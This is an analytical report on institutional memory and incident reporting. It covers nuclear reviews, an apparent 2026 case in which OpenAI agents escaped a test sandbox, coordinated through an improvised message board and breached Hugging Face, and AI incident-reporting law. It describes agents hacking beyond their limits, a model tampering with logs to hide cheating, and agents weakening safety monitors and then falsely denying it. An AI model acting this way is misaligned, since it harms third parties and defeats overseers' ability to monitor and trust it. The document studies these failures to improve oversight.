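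The review helps prevent forgetting because it compares the plant with modern standards. The engineers who estimated the highest likely flood back in 1970 may have retired long ago, and without a review nobody has a particular reason to ask whether their estimate is still right. A ten-year interval suits questions like this but is too long for faults like the corrosion at Davis-Besse, which could begin after one review and become dangerous before the next.

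The consequences of a review depend on national law. In 2021 the French regulator made a long list of improvements a binding condition for running the country's 32 oldest reactors beyond 40 years. A regulator with weaker powers, or less will to use them, may receive the report without requiring any changes.

### Tsunami estimates at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant had been through Japan's ten-yearly reviews. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the plant, which stood ten metres above the sea. The water knocked out nearly all the emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

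TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, had an estimate close to the tsunami's actual height. In 2002 a government panel of earthquake experts concluded that an earthquake like the one that devastated Sanriku in 1896 could happen anywhere along the same ocean trench, including off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers modelled the 1896 earthquake there and got a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant, whose defences were designed for 5.7 metres. Managers asked a society of civil engineers to study the method further and built nothing in the meantime. TEPCO gave the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

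TEPCO had calculated the danger at Fukushima less than three years before the accident, so nobody had forgotten it. The company's defenders say that experts disputed the panel's 2002 conclusion, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives in 2025. Doubt was a reason to study the estimate, but a weak reason to do nothing in the meantime. The panel put the chance of such an earthquake in any one stretch of the trench at about 6% in 30 years, or roughly 1 in 500 a year. Suppose there was only one chance in ten that the panel was right about Fukushima, and that a flood on that scale would almost certainly damage a core. The risk over a single year would still have been about 1 in 5,000, which is 200 times the NRC's threshold for a precursor.

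Another Japanese company acted on a new estimate in time. When the local government published higher tsunami forecasts in 2007, the owner of the Tokai No. 2 plant, farther down the coast, raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The wave in 2011 reached 5.4 metres. Water came through an unfinished section and disabled one of the three pumps that cooled the emergency generators, but the other two kept working, and the reactor cooled down safely. The comparison is not entirely fair to TEPCO, because raising a wall by about a metre was much easier than defending Fukushima against a wave three times the height it was built for. But TEPCO could have installed watertight doors and put spare generators on higher ground in far less time than it would have taken to build a new seawall.

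The regulator had a chance to force the decision in 2006, when it issued new earthquake guidelines that also covered tsunamis and asked every plant to check itself against them. But it set no binding deadline. Japan's parliamentary inquiry found that TEPCO had planned to finish in 2009 and then quietly moved the date to 2016. In February 2011 the regulator approved another ten years of operation for the oldest reactor at the site, though the tsunami question was still open.

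At Davis-Besse, the regulator had the power to shut the plant but bargained over the shutdown date. Japan's regulator had asked for a review that the company could put off without penalty. A 2012 law gave a new Japanese regulator the power to make existing reactors meet new standards and to shut down those that do not.

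## OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Like TEPCO, OpenAI had evidence of a danger before the accident, but it had weeks to act where TEPCO had years. On 21 July 2026 the company disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into Hugging Face. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on a sealed test environment to keep them off the internet. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck left the environment to look for answers elsewhere.

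The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the agents had only simulated every destructive command they sent to the company's cloud systems. The breach was an incident, but it was arguably also a near-miss because it could have done far more damage.

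### Who noticed what

The agents were working on separate tasks and were not supposed to communicate. On 12 May one of them left a note in an internal software store, asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and began leaving their own, and the store became an improvised message board. The table shows what people at OpenAI noticed after that.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
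|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that OpenAI has described |
| 27 June | A security alert led on-call staff to the message board and to suspicious activity on the internal network | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage the day before, responders found that an unauthorised user had full control of the store | Closed the known holes, rebuilt the store and restarted the tests on 7 July |
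| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data were safe |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Began to investigate |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Contacted Hugging Face and shut down the tests |

The repair of 5 July held for about a day after the restart. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board later that day. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and were active there until 13 July. OpenAI had fixed the faults the agents exploited without asking why they were looking for faults. NASA did much the same in 1983, when it repaired the shuttle's tiles and closed the matter.

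OpenAI then took another six days to notice anything, and learned of its own role almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials OpenAI had found, Hugging Face said it had already cancelled them because of the break-in. By then Hugging Face had called in the FBI, according to The Decoder.

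Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI. The company asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour independently, but only for 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). Their analysis therefore does not test OpenAI's account of the decisions made in May, in June and on 5 July, which matter most here.

### Recognising a warning and passing it on

An organisation can miss a warning because nobody recognises it, because the people who see it do not pass it on, or because the organisation forgets it. OpenAI's account contains good evidence of the first two causes but none of forgetting.

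The staff on call on 27 June failed to recognise how serious the warning was. They knew that agents were using a message board and moving through the network, but they let the test continue. OpenAI has not explained their reasoning. ExploitGym requires agents to hack, so staff probably took a security alert during the test for expected behaviour. They may also have grown used to strange behaviour in such tests, which would be normalisation of deviance, but OpenAI describes no series of earlier alerts that staff had ignored.

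OpenAI also had some reason from outside the company to take an escape seriously. In April, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its model Mythos had escaped a sealed test environment, according to Fortune (2026). But Anthropic had told the model to try. A reader could reasonably have concluded that models escape only when asked to, and OpenAI had not asked its models to escape.

The warning from late May seems not to have spread beyond the team that saw it. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the message board existed. On-call staff had identified the board again on 27 June, so two groups inside the company knew about it before 5 July, but the people deciding whether to restart the tests did not. United Airlines, by contrast, at least warned its own pilots about the approach to Dulles in 1974.

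The silence in May probably did further harm. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June, with access to the store and the notes earlier models had left there. That description fits the research model that later did most of the hacking. OpenAI says that the agents that set up the second message board had been trained while the first one existed, and that training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication. Clearing the store on 5 July removed the notes but not what the model had learned. If the team's observation had reached the right people in May, OpenAI would have had about two weeks to clean up before the training began.

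Forgetting is a poor explanation because so little time passed. The fastest rate of forgetting that economists have proposed for any organisation is a half-life of 2.4 months, a disputed estimate for the Liberty shipyards. Even at that rate, OpenAI would have retained about 74% of its knowledge between 26 May and 27 June, and 93% between 27 June and 5 July. The shipyard estimate describes production skill, and a busy on-call team may lose track of an alert much faster. But forgetting cannot explain why the leaders were unaware of the message board, because nobody had told them about it.

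OpenAI published two slightly different judgments of its own conduct on the same day. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that they "should have".

### The emails that executives set aside

The New York Times reported on 29 September that two employees had warned top executives months before the breach. The article, also published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), describes emails in which they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

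This failure was different because the employees recognised a danger and told the people in charge, who put the schedule first. Shuttle managers did something similar in October 2002, when the space station's timetable gave them a reason to dismiss a foam strike. Reminding the decision-makers of the danger would not have helped much in either case, because they had just heard about it.

The newspaper saw the emails, so the exchange almost certainly took place. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the two employees, who spoke anonymously. A spokesman replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*.

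In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) concludes that the company raced ahead regardless and that the board should replace its management. The emails support the first conclusion only in a general sense. They were about monitoring, and nothing in the reporting suggests that the executives who answered them knew about the message board.

The employees were right about monitoring, though. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its internal coding, but not on the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI says that the monitors it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned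 from the incident. A fairer trial would use the monitors as they were in June, or a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had tuned them to find.

### What the old logs held

After the breach, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past runs and found that agents had first written a stray file to the software store on 20 April, three weeks before the first message. It also found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that in May agents had already hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity led to the July breach.

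By late September the number of cases had grown to over a dozen, including attempts to get into the websites of US government bodies, according to 杨's summary of the Times report. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. These dates are not good evidence of when agents behaved worst, because OpenAI has searched some periods and some kinds of run more thoroughly than others, and its searches could miss kinds of incident it didn't think to look for.

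Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, notes that in the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026) adds Google to the list and says the attacks took place without the companies' knowledge. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* says the breach prompted the admissions by Anthropic and Meta.

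If the companies really did not know, the evidence went unused until somebody else's accident gave them a reason to look. A log that nobody reads adds nothing to institutional memory, like the flood history that American towns keep on file. "Without the company's knowledge" can also mean that some staff knew and their leaders did not, as at OpenAI in May. To tell which was the case, we would need each company to publish who had seen what, and of these companies only OpenAI has partly done so.

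People can still go back to unread logs later, unlike the cockpit audio that planes erase after a near-miss. In August, OpenAI could still reconstruct what had happened in April. State attorneys general have since asked the company to preserve its internal documents, which gives it an outside reason to keep them for now.

AI logs also carry a risk that flight recorders do not, because the model being recorded may try to alter them. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their own work to hide cheating from automatic graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors rely on. A company that depends on searching old runs has to keep those logs safe from tampering as its models become more capable.

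### Two pauses

OpenAI's first response was to halt all training and use of the research model, which it had done by 25 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, its main safety document. Eight days later its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its test environments and moved staff to security and safety work.

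The stronger environments did not hold for long. On 20 September OpenAI gave a research model clues from a public blog post and asked it to identify the author. The model was supposed to have no live internet access, but it found a way to reach a public chatbot. According to *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026), it first tested the connection by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions. It used 14 to pass on clues from the blog post and four to get help with browsing the web or escaping by another route.

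This escape involved one model and a chatbot, and did much less than the agents had done by 27 June, yet OpenAI reacted far more strongly. In June it had let a single test continue. This time it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* records. It also announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网.

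The comparison is the best evidence that OpenAI had become more cautious, since it measures behaviour rather than promises, but it can't show why. The company may have learned a lesson about its agents, or it may have wanted to avoid another scandal while prosecutors, journalists and customers were watching. Caution meant only to avoid a scandal would fade as soon as they stopped watching.

Zinner asks who should decide when to resume after a containment failure. Here, the company that had lost control decided. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it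 was still working out the standard when it ended the pause three days later.

### Rules, equipment and the people on call

By December OpenAI had turned much of its response into rules and software, most of all in the design of its training environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the offline environment where the company now trains frontier models, which has several independent barriers around it. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the work automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

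| Change | Where the lesson now sits | How OpenAI could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Offline training environment | Equipment | Staff grant exceptions for work that needs the internet |
| Central system for stopping models | Equipment, with people deciding when to use it | Staff hesitate to stop expensive work |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning during training and tests | Rule and equipment | Someone narrows its coverage or weakens it |
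| Pausing after a severe alert unless staff can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | Rule, carried out by people on call | False alarms make staff impatient |
| Safety cases | Rule and records | They become paperwork |
| Reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and then to release | Rule | Reviewers give way to deadlines |

The 30-minute rule applies most directly to what went wrong in June, when the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts now have half an hour to find a reason to let a test continue. NASA's managers made the same mistake with both shuttles when they expected engineers to prove that a flight was unsafe. Half an hour should also be quick enough, since the agents in July took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to controlling several clusters of servers.

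But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, so it would have stopped the June test only if someone had classed that alert as severe. OpenAI was still writing the criteria in August. Its plan lists unauthorised coordination between agents as one possible trigger, and that trigger would have covered the message board.

Cost is another weakness. Islanders on Simeulue keep running uphill after false alarms because it takes only a few minutes. Stopping a large training run is far more expensive, and OpenAI has already complained of "significant cost and delays" from its safety work. If most severe alerts turn out to be harmless, the people on call will face growing pressure to find a reason to continue. A log of every severe alert, recording how long it took to stop the work or why the work continued, would let outsiders see whether that was happening.

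OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes the system that now stops the models. It connects to every workload in which a research model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the models stop too. This is a better design than the water fog equipment at King's Cross, which did nothing unless somebody remembered how to turn it on. A new employee who has never heard of the Hugging Face breach can use Control Room, although somebody still has to decide to intervene.

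At OpenAI, the people who maintain this kind of software now work alongside AI agents. ABC News reported that on 20 October the company described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI noticed both cases, unlike the warnings it missed in July. It said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, an agent that does not know why a monitor exists can undo a lesson built into the software without any person deciding to, a way of forgetting that the Underground and NASA did not have to worry about.

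The company also uses its strongest models to attack the new environment continually. The models have found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks, the same broad kinds of behaviour as in the summer. Besides leading to repairs, these tests may act like the false alarms on Simeulue by reminding staff every few weeks or days that the danger is real. They will keep doing so only if the findings reach the people who decide on training and release, and those people treat each one as a narrow escape rather than proof that the defences work.

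It is too early to know how long this will last. By 5 December, four and a half months had passed since OpenAI disclosed the breach. If its extra caution had a half-life of three years, about 92% would remain; with a half-life of one year, about 77% would. Outsiders could not tell from the company's behaviour which was the case, particularly since the September escape and the October disclosures will have renewed its worry. NASA's organisational reforms after Challenger were also largely intact at this stage, and managers undid some of the most important ones ten years later. AI companies replace their models and software so quickly that they may face a comparable test sooner, perhaps the next time a severe alert threatens to delay a release.

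The lessons that depend on people are already harder to keep. WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees at the start of October who say it punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. They also fear that the company will go back on a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denies this and says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. The public evidence does not settle who is right. But two employees had already seen executives set their warnings aside, and colleagues who believe the three were punished will be more hesitant to email the next warning, even if they are mistaken.

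## Rules for reporting AI incidents

When a company keeps a near-miss to itself, the lesson may be forgotten when staff leave or priorities change. Reporting it to an outside body creates a second record that survives those changes.

The main laws in force in Europe and the United States in December 2026 are the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. The US federal government has told developers to disclose incidents, but its published practices are voluntary.

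### The European Union

The AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

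A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 sets more precise deadlines. After learning of an incident, a company has two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. It sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. The company analyses the causes itself. The code covers near-misses only as background to a serious incident, so a company that has had only near-misses does not have to report them.

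The AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

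OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) argues that the breach may fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, since it killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. It links to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), but that paper concludes that the breach was reportable, though future ones may not be. Non-binding guidance from the Commission supports Herbosch by including cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents.

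The uncertainty has practical effects. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office still knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the law's incident categories require actual harm; the exception is the category for models that deceive their developers.

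The state does not have to investigate a report. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that does not identify companies, while the reports stay confidential. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, explains that the law lets companies design their own precautions because they know most about their own models, and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. The study adds that California still needs to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

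State officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's AI safety law, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should not have vetoed his earlier, broader bill. After the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

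California can still investigate in other ways. Its attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. But the state has to know about an incident before it can issue a subpoena over it.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. They define an incident essentially as California does, so they will speed up reports but cover the same few events. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met that definition.

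### The federal process

In early October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report an escape.

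On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near-miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

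Recommended practices include notifying the government, telling affected parties and sharing information publicly. Companies should also preserve evidence, find the root cause and check that their containment works before they resume. Executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart work, but only after learning of the risks, according to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. Such a rule might have helped at OpenAI in July, when the leaders handling the outage did not know that agents had a message board.

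The agencies have described the definition inconsistently. NSA's press release defines control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", which would exclude many harmless escapes that the document includes. A company that did not want to report an incident could cite the press release.

Other federal measures are unfinished. NIST, the government's standards institute, still listed sharing incident information as future work in its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). A 2022 law requires critical infrastructure operators to report cyberattacks, but *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule to put it into effect was still waiting for White House review in November. That rule will place the duty on the victim of an attack, not on the developer whose model carried it out. The FRONTIER Act, a bill described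 in *Congress moves at tech pace*, would add federal incident reporting and independent audits.

### Two events under each rule

The Hugging Face breach did limited damage. In October, Anthropic disclosed a milder case. Anthropic had told a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to Hoefer. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

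| Rule | Deadline after discovery | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Disputed, but OpenAI reported it | Probably not reportable |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Not reportable, according to officials | Almost certainly not reportable |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not reportable | Almost certainly not reportable |
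| Federal practices (voluntary) | None that binds | Control incident | Probably a control incident |

The visa applications do not meet the legal criteria because they hurt nobody and involved no apparent deception of Anthropic. Both events also happened during testing, and Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts question how far the European AI Office's powers cover testing.

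Only the federal definition clearly covers a harmless escape. It classes the visa case as an incident, not a near-miss, because the model crossed a boundary. An agent that found a hole in its test environment but did not use it would be a near-miss. The federal rule has the broadest definition in the table, but it is also the only voluntary rule there. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government, but a company under more pressure might not report a similar case.

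### The Medicare portal and other late reports

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to notify the government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. The government learned of the breach in September. Information Age reports that the prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

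Such delays have two parts, which need different remedies. The table shows each part separately for three cases. Hoefer describes the Philadelphia case, in which an Anthropic model sent the police a false tip while it was being tested.

| Event | When it happened | When the company noticed | When it told the affected party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | June | About August | September |
| Philadelphia police tip | July | Late September | Early October |
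| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July |

A deadline of 15 days from discovery would have saved about two weeks in the Medicare case and no time in Philadelphia. Better monitoring could have saved about two months in each case. Such a deadline also gives companies a reason not to search their old logs, because they have nothing to report until they find something.

None of the AI laws described here requires a developer to tell the victim of an incident. Developers report to regulators in the EU, California and, from 2027, New York and Illinois. If the victim were the Australian government, it would have to rely on one of those regulators to pass the news on. The federal practices advise telling affected parties but don't require it.

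### GovAI's seven recommendations

The fullest set of proposals is in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the AI governance think tank GovAI in September 2026. Kara points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from AI companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, not from the mandatory reporting systems. The table matches each recommendation with a weakness that the events of 2026 exposed.

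| Recommendation | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
| Make near-misses reportable | The laws leave out events like the visa applications |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face breach happened during a test |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near-misses | OpenAI's outside investigators analysed only one week |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face called in the FBI before OpenAI identified itself |
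| Specify which data developers must keep | OpenAI could trace events back to April only because it still had the logs |
| Test safe harbours for early, candid reports | Companies fear that a report will help people sue them |
| Require plans for repairs, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI's repair of 5 July held for about a day |

It is as important for reporting rules to cover incidents during testing as it is for them to cover near-misses. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) draws on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biology, but the regime it proposes applies only after a company has deployed a model, so it would probably have missed the Hugging Face breach. The proposal is stricter than current law in other ways.

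The deadline for a near-miss report matters too. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's on-call staff to the message board. With a 15-day deadline, the company could have waited until 12 July to report it, the day after the agents broke into Hugging Face. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have had to report by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in.

Even the faster report might not have prevented the breach. The people on call did not think the alert was serious enough to stop the test, so they might not have thought it reportable either. If they had reported it, a regulator would have had to read, understand and respond to the report within 11 days. The more dependable benefit is that somebody would have had to describe the message board in writing to fill in the form, and the leaders who restarted the tests a week later might have seen that description.

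### Four objections

A candid report lists what failed, who knew about it and when. Hoefer notes that such a report would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. OpenAI already faces a subpoena from California's attorney general, so its lawyers have good reason to want short reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours from liability for what companies report, and penalties for careless or deliberate misreporting.

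The aviation waiver sets a reasonable limit on such protection, because the FAA can still act on evidence from other sources. Similar rules for AI could stop regulators from using a company's report against it but let them use its logs. The comparison is imperfect because the aviation waiver protects individuals, while a safe harbour for AI would protect corporations, which have far more to lose and have lawyers who can find loopholes. GovAI's suggestion to start with a trial scheme therefore seems sensible.

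Reports could also leak. A regulator's files would describe flaws that other companies had not yet fixed, and an account of how agents escaped could help hackers or end up in the training data of later models. These risks are a good reason to delay publication and remove technical details, but not to withhold reports from the regulator. SB 53 already keeps its reports confidential.

The federal practices recommend scoring incidents by severity, which would let a regulator read most reports briefly and investigate only a few. This would help if there were too many reports to read, as some people worry. Johnson writes that researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. NASA's aviation system handles more reports than that in a month, and NASA issues only about one alert for every 250. But a pilot's report is usually a short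 account of one flight, whereas an agent's escape can leave an enormous volume of logs.

The hardest objection to answer is that penalties can reduce reporting. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York's law gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest. Penalties can also discourage companies from looking for incidents, since a company that doesn't find any has nothing to report or lie about. Lawmakers could reduce that temptation by requiring companies to monitor their tests and by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident. Nobody has yet tested whether this would work for AI companies.

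Matias and Zhang also point out that developers cannot observe what happens to models that anyone can download. A reporting duty that falls only on developers will miss incidents with those models, even if companies comply fully.

### Voluntary records

Without broad legal duties to report AI incidents, most of the public record comes from volunteers, journalists and the companies themselves. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited a survey that found only two organisations actively collecting reports of AI incidents from the public. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, many of them based on news stories. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor searches the news automatically and also records "hazards", events that could have led to harm.

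A database built on news stories can include a near-miss only if somebody tells a reporter about it. That is unlikely for an escape inside a company's own test, particularly if the company has not noticed it. Such a database could not have included OpenAI's message board until July 2026, although staff had known about it since May. Events also tend to reach the news long after they happen. Most of the cases OpenAI had published by mid-October dated from May or June, so counting them by publication date would place them months too late.

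Changes in press attention also make it harder to study how fast people forget. Suppose 100 incidents happen every year, and reporters cover 40 of them in the year after a scandal but only 10 of them two years later. The database would show a 75% fall, and a reader might conclude that companies had become safer even though the number of incidents had not changed.

Companies' own post-mortems contain far more detail, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each chose what to cover and when to publish. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and let outside researchers examine part of it, and Anthropic published a long report on its own escapes. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and disclosed it only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta.

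Outside review has so far depended on the companies' choices too. Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established cybersecurity firms. Those organisations may understand AI agents better than conventional security firms do. But a company that picks its own investigator and decides which dates to examine can, even unintentionally, leave out the most awkward part of what happened.

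AI companies have also agreed to share some information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). An agent escaping by itself does not clearly fit any of these categories, although the flaw it used might count. The institute found it unclear how companies were using the agreement. If the agreement works well, it could spread warnings between companies, something airlines had no system for in 1974.

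### What older systems have and AI lacks

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries to find ideas for AI, and its working definition of an incident includes near-misses. Four features of the aviation and nuclear systems seem especially useful for helping institutions remember lessons.

| Feature | Older example | EU | California |
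|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for people who report | NASA's ASRS | Whistleblower protection | Whistleblower protection for some employees |
| Independent investigation | NTSB | Possible but not required | Not required |
| Public tracking of recommendations | NTSB | Absent | Absent |
| Scheduled re-examination | Ten-yearly reviews of nuclear plants | Yearly, but only of a company's safety framework | Yearly, but only of a company's safety framework |

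The federal practices recommend outside auditors, but because they are voluntary they cannot guarantee any of the four.

People who report AI incidents are only partly protected. SB 53 shields certain employees from retaliation, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Whistleblower laws protect people who expose a danger their employer has ignored, such as the OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring, while the aviation waiver protects people who admit their own mistakes. An engineer who wrongly let a test continue, as happened on 27 June, has no such protection under either law and may be the only person who knows why it happened.

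No rule requires an independent investigation, even of a serious incident. The AI Office can demand documents and bring in experts, but it decides case by case whether to do so.

Nobody publicly tracks whether companies carry out recommendations. OpenAI has published a long list of changes since the breach, but no outside body records whether the company has made each one. If OpenAI dropped one of them in 2028, the public might never find out. GovAI's seventh recommendation, that regulators check whether companies have made their repairs, would partly fill this gap.

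None of GovAI's seven recommendations calls for re-examining old incidents on a schedule. SB 53 and the European code both require large developers to review their safety frameworks every year, whereas nuclear plants undergo full reviews every ten years. But each company reviews its own framework and does not have to check whether the safeguards prompted by past near-misses still work. Ten years would be far too long to wait for that check in AI, so a regulator could require it before each major new model, when the company is most likely to have replaced the old safeguards.

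## How fast the public, investors and AI companies discount AI incidents

Scheduled reviews matter most if people would otherwise stop paying attention, but nobody has measured how soon people do so after an AI incident. The closest evidence comes from American opinion polls, which show that worry about AI rose in the year before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026 and changed little in the two months after the disclosure.

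### Polls before and after the breach

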